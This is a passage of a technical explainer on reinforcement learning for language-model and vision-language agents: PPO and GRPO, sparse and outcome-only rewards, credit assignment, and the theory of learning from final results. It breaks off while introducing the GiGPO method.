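# Sparse Rewards and Action-Only Optimisation in Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model and Vision-Language Agents, and the Degradation They Can Cause

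## How a language-model agent is trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number (the reward) based on the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that choices followed by high rewards become more likely. Developers use it to train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and vision-language models, which also take in images. Such a model becomes an agent when it acts in an environment over several turns, for example by running web searches or moving objects around a simulated kitchen.

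An agent's reward is often sparse, meaning that it is zero on nearly every turn and the agent receives a single score at the end. The reward also usually depends only on the agent's actions, not on the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Research groups have reported that under this kind of training, an agent's reasoning can become repetitive or stop depending on the input, correct answers can become less likely, and tool calls (requests to run an outside program) can become malformed. Most of the evidence comes from open models with about 0.5 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so it may not apply to much larger models.

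### One turn of a card game

Points24, a version of the 24-points card game, illustrates the whole training loop. Zhai, Bai and colleagues built it for *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent sees an image of four playing cards with an unfinished formula below them. Each turn, it adds one symbol to the formula, which must use every card once and equal 24 when complete. Jacks, queens and kings count as 10.

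If the cards are 1, 2, 10 and 1, and the formula so far is "(2", the agent's observation is an image showing both. A text prompt gives the rules, lists the possible symbols (the numbers 1 to 10, four arithmetic operators, brackets and the equals sign) and asks for a reply in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A good reply first lists the cards and the formula. It then gives the thought, which is the agent's reasoning in words. Here, the agent reasons that "(2" is incomplete and that, since (2+10)*(1+1)=24, the next symbol should be "+". The last field holds the action, "+".

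A short program called a parser searches the reply for the action field and passes its contents to the game. The rest of the reply, including the thought, never reaches the game. If the parser finds no usable action, it picks one at random.

The game then checks the move. If the agent plays a number that is not on the cards or that it has already used, the move is illegal, so the formula stays the same and the reward is −1. If the symbol is legal, the game adds it to the formula and gives a reward of 0. The agent then gets a new image, now with "(2+" under the cards. The episode (one complete attempt) ends when the agent plays "=" or after 20 turns. Playing "=" earns 10 if the formula equals 24 and −1 if it doesn't.

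Building the solution above from an empty formula takes twelve turns, so a flawless episode earns a reward of zero on each of the first eleven turns and ten on the last. Some deals have no solution, so even a perfect player would lose them.

### Policy, return and advantage

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do. Here it is the model itself with its current parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ denotes the probability that it produces output $a$ in situation $s$. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

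$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same card game, uses $\gamma = 0.9$. At the first turn, the ten points received on turn twelve are then worth $10 \times 0.9^{11}$, or about 3.1.

The raw return doesn't reliably show whether an action was good, because some deals are easy and others are hopeless. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an action or a whole episode turned out than expected. A win has an advantage close to zero on a deal the agent nearly always wins, and a large advantage on a deal it nearly always loses.

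A language model generates text by continuing it, so an agent's episode has to be presented as text. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025), a system for training agents over several turns, joins each turn's observation, thought and action in order into a single sequence called the trajectory. The model gives each token a probability based on everything before it, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens that the agent wrote is the probability of its behaviour in that episode. The training algorithm can therefore treat a five-turn episode much like one long answer, so methods from single-answer tasks such as mathematics problems carry over with little change.

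The observations are in the same sequence as the agent's own output, even though the agent did not write them. Training commonly excludes them with a loss mask, a rule for which tokens count in training. *CriticSearch* (2025), for example, masks the text that a search engine returns. Zhai and colleagues take a simpler approach for Points24 and treat each turn as a separate input and output, which works because the formula in the image already records the earlier moves.

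### The policy gradient and PPO

Most of the methods in this field are policy-gradient methods. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give, the update follows the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would make output $a_t$ more probable in situation $s_t$. The formula multiplies this term by the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ and averages the results over the $N$ outputs in the batch. A positive advantage makes an output more probable, a negative advantage makes it less probable, and an output with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum.

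Collecting episodes is expensive, so it is tempting to take several update steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues found that with the plain formula this often leads to destructively large changes in the policy. Their remedy was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, through the ratio of the probabilities $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ that the two give to the same output,

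$$\rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\right)$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. The objective increases as that probability rises to 0.12, then stays flat, so raising it further gains nothing on this batch. If the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls and levels off at 0.08. Because of the minimum, the unclipped term applies when an update has moved the probability the wrong way, for example by making an action with a positive advantage less likely, and its gradient still pushes the probability back.

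Schulman and colleagues tested the clipped objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty. Their networks had only two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the clipped objective as the background to its own alternative.

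PPO also needs the advantage, and for that it trains a critic, a learned function $V(s)$ that estimates the return still to come from situation $s$. The usual recipe, generalised advantage estimation, starts from the surprise at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up the surprises from step $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is a second setting between 0 and 1. Say that the critic expects a return of 2 before a move and 5 after it, with no reward in between and no discount. Then $\delta_t$ is 3, and the move gets credit long before the game is over. This only helps if the critic is right, of course. For the card games, Zhai and colleagues used a small three-layer network on top of the vision-language model's internal states as their critic.

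### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic for two reasons. A critic for a language model is typically another model of about the same size as the one being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Also, usually only the last token of an answer gets a reward, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token before it.

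GRPO instead makes $G$ attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. If $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, an attempt $i$ that earned the reward $R_i$ has the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

The clipped objective is the same as in PPO. Wang and colleagues run sixteen attempts from each starting position. If four succeed with a reward of 1 and twelve fail with a reward of 0, the mean is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, including the tokens of bad moves in a successful attempt. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the group does nothing to improve the agent's play.

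The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because it calculates each attempt's advantage relative to the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. This is practical for short mathematics answers but harder for agents, because each sample is a whole episode of interaction with an environment.

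Wang and colleagues found that PPO did better than GRPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but worse on FrozenLake, a game in which moves can slip at random. They think this is probably because the randomness makes it hard for a critic to estimate the value of a position, and that explanation is plausible.

### The KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the starting model

Two extra terms commonly go into the objective. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

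$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours text to which the reference model assigns low probability. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO subtracts it directly in the objective. PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of data, but the policy can still move a long way over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty discourages this by penalising distance from the model the policy started from. The choice of $\beta$ varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, while Wang and colleagues used 0.001 in their basic version and removed the penalty in a later one.

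The entropy bonus adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, to the objective. This discourages the agent from settling on one habit before it has tried the alternatives. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning* that this is much less straightforward for text than for a choice among a few buttons. A phone-control agent may have only six kinds of action, but a reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,100 allows $32{,}100^{100}$ different strings. The ordinary bonus encourages variety in all 100 tokens, even though most of them don't affect which action the parser extracts.

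Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, such as writing a readable action or finishing a formula. The usual first stage is therefore supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example replies token by token. For Points24, Zhai and colleagues used a solver program to generate 50,000 example turns with thoughts and actions. They had no such solver for household tasks, so they collected about 45,000 turns from GPT-4V, a commercial vision-language model. They fine-tuned for one pass over this data, then began reinforcement learning from the resulting model. The SFT model also commonly serves as the reference for the KL penalty. For most of their games, Wang and colleagues started from a general instruction-following model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

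### The test environments

Besides Points24, a few environments come up again and again in this literature.

- ALFWorld, which *ALFWorld* (2020) introduced, simulates household chores. In an example from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the agent reads that it is in a room with an armchair and a coffee table, and its task is to put a pillow in the armchair. Zhai and colleagues gave 50 points for finishing the task, 1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for an action that is not possible at that moment.
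- WebShop, from *WebShop* (2022), is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a written request. The reward arrives once, at the purchase, and lies between 0 and 1.
- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot go backwards, so one bad push can ruin the attempt. The version in *RAGEN* gives +1 for each box on a target, −1 for each box off target, +10 for solving the puzzle and −0.1 for every action.
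- FrozenLake asks the agent to cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. A move goes where the agent intended only one time in three. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0.
- ScienceWorld is a text simulation of elementary-school science, with 30 tasks on 10 topics according to *ScienceWorld* (2022). As *Knowledge-enhanced Agents for Interactive Text Games* (2023) describes it, the environment returns a score after each action, and the score rises when the agent reaches subgoals.
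- In search-based question answering, the agent alternates between reasoning and search queries until it writes an answer. The standard reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.
- The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a benchmark of tool use. The model gets a request and a list of available functions, and has to produce calls with the right names and arguments. It is a test with a pass or a fail for each task, and researchers who train on similar tasks choose their own rewards.

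FrozenLake and search-based question answering, as usually set up, give a reward only at the end, while Sokoban, ScienceWorld and Zhai and colleagues' ALFWorld give some rewards along the way. Points24 is closer to the first group. It penalises illegal moves immediately, but a legal symbol earns 0 whether it leads towards 24 or makes 24 impossible.

WebShop is unusual because its reward comes late but gives partial credit. According to *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025), the reward is the number of requested attributes and options that the product has, plus one if the price is within the limit, divided by the total number of requirements. A further factor lowers the result if the product is the wrong type. For example, if a shopper asks for two attributes, one option and a maximum price, there are four requirements, and a product of the right type that misses only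 the option scores 0.75. The agent can learn from this score that the purchase was nearly right, but not which of its clicks were mistakes.

Rewards of this kind also depend partly on the experimenter's choices. An experimenter can remove the subgoal points from ALFWorld and reward the agent only at the end of the task, so two studies that report ALFWorld results may have used quite different training signals.

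### RL4VLM, the early baseline

Zhai and colleagues' method is known by the name of its code repository, RL4VLM. Wei and colleagues describe it as the first framework to fine-tune vision-language agents with reinforcement learning. It combines the pieces above in the most direct way. Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, with SFT and then with PPO, which used a critic and rewards from the environment. They archived the code in December 2024, but later papers on vision-language agents still use the method as a baseline.

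Reinforcement learning worked well on short tasks. On NumberLine, where the agent moves a number up or down to a target, success rose from 24.8% after SFT to 89.4%. On EZPoints, a two-card version of the formula game with a target of 12, it rose from 23.0% to 50.0%. The gain on ALFWorld was smaller, from 17.7% to 21.7%. The figures after reinforcement learning are the best points on the training curves, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

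On Points24, the success rate was 2.6% after SFT and 2.3% at its best during reinforcement learning, a difference too small to be meaningful over 200 test episodes. The average return rose from −13.5 to −11.8, which still amounts to roughly a dozen penalties per episode. Wei and colleagues ran the same comparison and got success rates of 3.0% and 2.5%. Points24 has nearly the same rules as EZPoints, but the agent must read four cards correctly instead of two, and a formula can take more than ten turns instead of four. Zhai and colleagues attributed most of the failures to misread cards or faulty reasoning.

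## Why one reward at the end of an episode teaches slowly

Misread cards and faulty reasoning explain most of the lost Points24 games. Reinforcement learning failed to correct these errors partly because of the reward. Nearly every game ended without a win, and even the reward for a win didn't indicate which moves had mattered.

### Sparse, delayed, noisy and outcome-only rewards

Rewards are sparse if only a few of $r_1, \dots, r_T$ in an episode of $T$ turns are nonzero. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the extreme case, a single reward after the last step, as typical for language models.

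That extreme case is an outcome-only reward, which depends only on the final result. A sparse reward can also credit some progress along the way. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text-based cooking game. The agent scores when it chops the tomato with the knife, but gets nothing for reading the cookbook or picking up the knife, although both help it finish the recipe.

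A delayed reward arrives some time after the action that earned it. For example, an agent that picks up a knife gets points only later, when it chops. A noisy reward varies even when the agent behaves the same way. In FrozenLake, for instance, the same move sometimes slides the agent into a hole.

These properties can occur separately. WebShop's reward is delayed and outcome-only, but it gives partial credit. Sokoban subtracts 0.1 for every action, so its reward is not sparse by the definition above, but the penalty is the same for good and bad pushes. The number of zero rewards is therefore only a rough guide to how much an agent can learn from a reward.

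Agents learn from sparse rewards, but not reliably. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with PPO on the environments' own scores, its task completion on validation tasks rose from 16% to 31% in the cooking game and from 12% to 22% in ScienceWorld. With the same training, LLaMA3-8B's task completion rose from 22% to 28% in the cooking game but fell from 36% to 26% in ScienceWorld.

### How often an episode succeeds

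Suppose that a task has $k$ necessary steps, that the agent gets each one right with probability $q$ independently of the others, and that any mistake is fatal. The episode then succeeds with probability

$$p = q^k$$

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task about once in every 9 attempts and a twenty-step task about once in every 87.

Many real tasks are more forgiving than this. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard in ALFWorld can close it and try another, whereas a Sokoban box pushed into a corner stays there. Points24 is in between, since an illegal symbol loses the agent a point but leaves the formula unchanged. Zhai and colleagues' agent started with a 2.6% success rate. If a game takes twelve correct symbols, that corresponds to getting each one right about 74% of the time. The figure is rough because some deals have no solution and formulas differ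 in length, but it shows that an agent can be fairly competent at each step and still almost never get the final reward.

The same arithmetic amplifies improvements in $q$. On a twenty-step task, raising $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the success rate from about 1% to 12%. A flat learning curve on a long task may therefore hide progress on individual steps, but the agent has to make that progress while successes are still rare.

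### Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a GRPO group of $G$ attempts has zero advantage throughout if all of them succeed or all of them fail, which happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 85% at $p = 0.02$. A batch of 32 groups at $p = 0.02$ contains 256 full episodes, but on average fewer than five groups contribute to the reward part of the update. The table combines this formula with the one for $q^k$.

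| Chance of getting each step right | Necessary steps | Episodes that succeed | Groups of eight with zero advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1% | 91% |

Increasing the group size from eight attempts to 64 reduces the share of wasted groups at $p = 0.02$ from 85% to 27%, but each group then takes eight times as many episodes. The formula is symmetrical, so very easy tasks waste as many groups as very hard ones. At $p = 0.98$, 85% of groups of eight also have no contrast.

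The probability $p$ here is for a single task, so an average over tasks can be misleading. If an agent always solves half of its training tasks and never solves the other half, every group has zero advantage, even though the average success rate of 50% looks ideal.

One response is to discard or avoid groups whose episodes all get the same reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. DAPO samples extra prompts and drops the groups that give no gradient, while GRESO predicts which prompts are likely to give equal rewards and skips them before generating anything. DAPO's extra sampling keeps the batch full, but the agent still has to run the episodes that are dropped. At $p = 0.02$, it has to run about 54 episodes for every usable group of eight.

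PPO doesn't need rewards to differ within a group, because it compares returns with its critic's predictions. But if no episode ever succeeds and there are no other rewards, an accurate critic predicts zero everywhere, and the advantages are again all zero.

### The same advantage for every token

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO doesn't identify which steps made the difference. In a group of eight attempts with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so every token of the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and every token of the seven failures gets about −0.38. Training therefore reinforces the successful agent's moves even if it wandered into the wrong room first, and it penalises nine good moves in a failed attempt as much as the one bad move.

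Good moves in failed attempts are the normal case. In the ten-step task with $q = 0.8$, if the agent carries on to the end after a mistake, about 78% of the steps in its failed episodes are correct:

$$\frac{q - p}{1 - p} = \frac{0.8 - 0.107}{1 - 0.107} \approx 0.78$$

Over enough episodes, training still pushes the agent in the right direction. A correct version of a given step appears in every success but in only 78% of the failures. In a group with one success and seven failures, the correct version's advantages add up on average to about $2.65 - 0.78 \times 7 \times 0.38$, or roughly +0.6, while the wrong versions together get about −0.6.

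This takes many episodes. Getting one particular step right in the ten-step task raises the chance of success from the average of 10.7% to 13.4%, a gain of 2.7 percentage points. But the result of a single episode is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Averaging over $n$ episodes shrinks this noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 130 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of the step's effect. A twenty-step task takes about 1,400. These figures depend on the assumption that any mistake makes the episode fail, and a good critic or a reward for individual steps could reduce them a lot.

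### Noise grows with the length of the episode

The gradient itself also gets noisier as episodes get longer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, analyse the simplest policy-gradient estimate, which multiplies the total reward $R$ of a trajectory by a sum over its tokens:

$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

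Here $T$ counts tokens instead of turns, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each $s_t$ averages to zero over the tokens the model could have written at that position, so the sum behaves like a random walk. If the tokens contribute about equally, the sum's variance grows in proportion to their number, so 100 times as many tokens give about 100 times the variance.

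The single reward at the end multiplies the whole sum, so a lucky or unlucky result affects every $s_t$ in the episode, including those from long before the luck occurred. If the agent received rewards along the way, an algorithm could scale each token's $s_t$ by only the rewards that came after that token.

Subtracting a baseline, such as GRPO's group average, reduces the variance. Li and colleagues argue that a plain average is a poor choice because it treats all attempts alike, even though some have much larger gradients than others. Their alternative is a weighted average that changes from token to token,

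$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}}$$

where $W_{i,t}$ is the accumulated squared size of the gradient in attempt $i$ up to token $t$. Calculating it exactly would take a separate backward pass for every token, so they approximate it from the probabilities that the model has already computed. Tokens that the model was nearly certain of add almost nothing to $W_{i,t}$, and surprising tokens add more.

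In their experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, training with the usual baselines improved scores for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly surged and performance collapsed. Training with the new baseline stayed stable, and groups of four attempts did as well as groups of 32, which cut the number of generated tokens by more than 65%. This is stronger evidence that noise causes the collapse than a correlation would be, because Li and colleagues changed the noise and the collapse went away. The tasks were reasoning problems, some with tools, so the result may differ in household simulations or web shops. The new baseline also gives no learning signal when all attempts in a group get the same reward, since any weighted average of equal rewards is that same reward.

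### How much information one result carries

Another way to see the problem is to count bits, the unit of information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an AI company's study of cheap fine-tuning, contains a short derivation. An agent writes its whole trajectory before it gets the reward, so the trajectory by itself reveals nothing new about which behaviour the task rewards. In a policy-gradient update, only the advantage $\hat A$ depends on the reward. The information that the update $g$ carries about the unknown reward function $\mathcal{R}$ therefore can't exceed the entropy of the advantage:

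$$I(g;\, \mathcal{R} \mid \text{history}) \le H(\hat A) \le \log_2 B$$

where $B$ is the number of different values that the advantage can take. If there are only two possible results, the limit is one bit per episode, however long the episode is and however large the model. Supervised training instead has a target at every token. Thinking Machines estimate that when episodes are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token.

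The reward at the end of an episode provides a full bit of information only if success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 2%, the average falls to 0.14 bits because almost every episode ends in the expected failure. At a success rate of 0%, the agent learns nothing from the reward.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that late in pre-training (the initial training on a huge collection of text) each token still offers a model about 3 bits of information. A reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens with a pass-or-fail reward offers at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent task of a million tokens offers at most 0.000001. The essay notes that these figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in internet text is worthless for any particular task. Partial credit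 would raise the ceiling, though probably by no more than a few useful bits.

Experiments with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original model fixed and trains small additional matrices, provide some evidence that reinforcement learning gives a model little to store. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Their smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, reached the same peak performance as training the whole model. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind once the dataset was large enough. These results are consistent with reinforcement learning supplying little information, but they don't show how many bits the model actually absorbed.

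Even with so little feedback, reinforcement learning on language models often works quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, notes that large gains can appear within as few as ten training steps, and that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts usually does worse than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a target at every token. The essay's explanation is that the few bits from a reward are all about success, while most of the bits in supervised training concern incidental wording. Ten bits are enough to pick out one strategy from 1,024 candidates if they all help identify which one succeeds.

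This is a good answer to the claim that so few bits can't achieve much. But the essay still accepts that reinforcement learning works only when the starting model already succeeds at a reasonable rate and needs to change in relatively few ways. This fits Zhai and colleagues' results, in which reinforcement learning helped greatly on NumberLine, where the agent already won about a quarter of its games, and not at all on Points24, where it almost never won. The two games differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

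The one-bit limit applies to policy-gradient algorithms. Thinking Machines note that an agent trained to predict its observations could learn far more from each episode, because the environment's responses contain information that a policy-gradient update doesn't use as a target.

### Whether step-by-step rewards are necessary in theory

The discussion so far covers how PPO, GRPO and similar methods use a final reward, but a better algorithm might learn more from it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares process supervision, where the data give the reward of every step, with outcome supervision, where the data for the same episodes give only the total. Jia and colleagues proved that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps $H$ (such as $H^3$, as opposed to $2^H$).

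Their method fits a reward function for single steps so that its sums match the recorded totals, then uses the fitted rewards as if someone had recorded them. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated value is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The quantity $C$ measures coverage, and most of the difficulty lies there. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often $\pi$ reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the policy that collected the data did so. If the data contain few examples of something that $\pi$ does all the time, $C$ is large.

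The proof that totals are enough relies on different routes passing through the same state. In a single episode, a fitted function could overvalue step 3 and undervalue step 7 by the same amount and still match that episode's total. If many episodes share a state in the middle, the data combine different beginnings with different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

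The theorem assumes that the episodes are independent samples from one fixed policy, that the total is a sum of step rewards which each depend only on the current state and action, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that $C$ is not too large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later compared how many episodes a learner needs with totals and with step rewards under similar conditions. If coverage is good, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with totals, against $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with step rewards. The extra factor of $H$ is unavoidable in the worst case. For a twenty-step task, that means roughly twenty times as many episodes, which is a large increase but far smaller than an exponential one.

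Language-model agents only partly meet these assumptions, and the most serious problem is coverage. A language model's input normally contains the whole history, so two attempts that differ in one early word are in different states for the rest of the episode, even if the agent is in the same room. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, for a related training method, that when each token is added to the context, $C$ essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories.

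In the twenty-step task with $q = 0.8$, $C$ depends heavily on how the state is defined. If the state is just the number of the current step, a perfect policy takes the correct action 1.25 times as often at each step as the agent that collected the data, so $C = 1.25$. If the state is the full history, the perfect policy produces the winning sequence $1/0.8^{20}$ times as often, so $C$ is about 87. The agent also needs about 87 attempts on average for one success, so in this case coverage is poor because success is rare.

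Additivity is also a problem, because many agent tasks succeed only if every step is right, so the outcome is a product of step results instead of a sum. Ren and Xie proved that learning from outcomes in these tasks can take on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even when nothing in the environment is random and coverage of single steps is good. The task is like a combination lock with $H$ two-way switches, where getting one switch wrong gives the same result as getting them all wrong. With twenty switches, their bound requires at least 262,144 episodes before the average shortfall can drop below one eighth. Putting the whole reward on the last step and including the history in the state restores additivity, but again makes coverage poor.

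These agents also train on-policy, learning from episodes they have just generated instead of from a fixed dataset. These episodes cover what the agent already does, but not necessarily what it should do. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner which collects its own data can also learn from outcomes alone, using at most about $H$ times as many episodes as it would need with step rewards. Their algorithm does this by trying the policies that look best under the most optimistic estimates consistent with its data. PPO and GRPO don't explore in this way. The result also requires that a single distribution of states and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do, which is again a strong assumption if every history is a separate state. Chen and colleagues also found a family of two-step problems without good coverage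 in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analysed a setting closer to actual practice, in which a simplified language model is trained by policy gradient with a reward for the correct complete answer. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of rewarded attempts needed to make that answer reliable grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. This is manageable when $\alpha$ is 5%. But when the model is hardly better than random guessing, $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, so the number of attempts grows exponentially. Rewarding each token avoids this growth, because the model then needs a reasonable chance of getting only the next token right. In their experiments, answers with an initial probability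 near zero stayed near zero under outcome rewards but improved under token rewards.

Their model has only one trainable layer, and each question has exactly one correct answer. An agent can usually complete a task in many ways, which makes $\alpha$ larger than this analysis suggests. Even so, the dependence on $\alpha$ is probably the best guide to when outcome rewards are good enough for on-policy agents. An agent that already succeeds fairly often has adequate coverage of successful behaviour, unlike one that almost never succeeds.

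Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from the data. For agents, this is plausible in environments where states recur, such as FrozenLake. If two attempts cross the same square and then diverge, they contain evidence about the moves made there, but standard GRPO gives each attempt a single advantage and never compares them at that square.

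## Assigning reward and credit to individual steps

Several methods give the agent feedback on individual steps. Some only redistribute the final reward by estimating which steps contributed to it, so the agent's goal stays the same. Others add new rewards for reaching a subgoal or taking an action that a language model rates as useful. These added rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change the agent's goal.

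### A learned critic

PPO's critic already redistributes the final reward. Suppose an agent wins an episode and receives a single reward of 1 at the end, and the critic estimated its chance of winning at 0.2 before turn six and 0.7 after it. If the algorithm relies on the critic completely ($\lambda = 0$), turn six gets an advantage of $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. If it uses the critic only as a baseline ($\lambda = 1$), turn six gets $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and turn seven gets $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. Either way, the credit varies from turn to turn, whereas GRPO would give every turn the same advantage.

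A low $\lambda$ removes the luck of later turns from the estimate, but any error in the critic then goes straight into the advantage. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe this trade-off through the direction of the update. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

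where a cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the estimate varies from episode to episode, and $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach. A larger batch reduces the effect of $\nu$ but can't raise the result above $c$. A critic usually lowers $\nu$, and its errors lower $c$ as well.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale was 144 for episodes of five actions and 4,032 for episodes of 200. With 128 episodes per batch, the formula gives a cosine of about $0.69c$ for the short episodes and $0.18c$ for the long ones. Critics should therefore help most when episodes are long and batches are small.

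Wei and colleagues found this pattern in language-model agents too. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, with a single reward at the end, based on hidden tests. PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512 episodes, but with 2,048 episodes the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. PPO with 128 episodes per batch matched GRPO with 512 episodes, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18–29% less computation, because it had no critic to train.

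This is the clearest comparison of the two methods by the compute they use, but each terminal result comes from a single training run. The critic also had unusual advantages. It received 250 updates before the agent's training began, and it had access to the grading tests and the target state, which the agent did not.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) gives credit to single steps without a critic. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, start with $N$ attempts at the same task, as in GRPO, and calculate an advantage for each whole attempt $\tau_i$:

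$$A^E(\tau_i) = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}(R(\tau_1), \dots, R(\tau_N))}{F}$$

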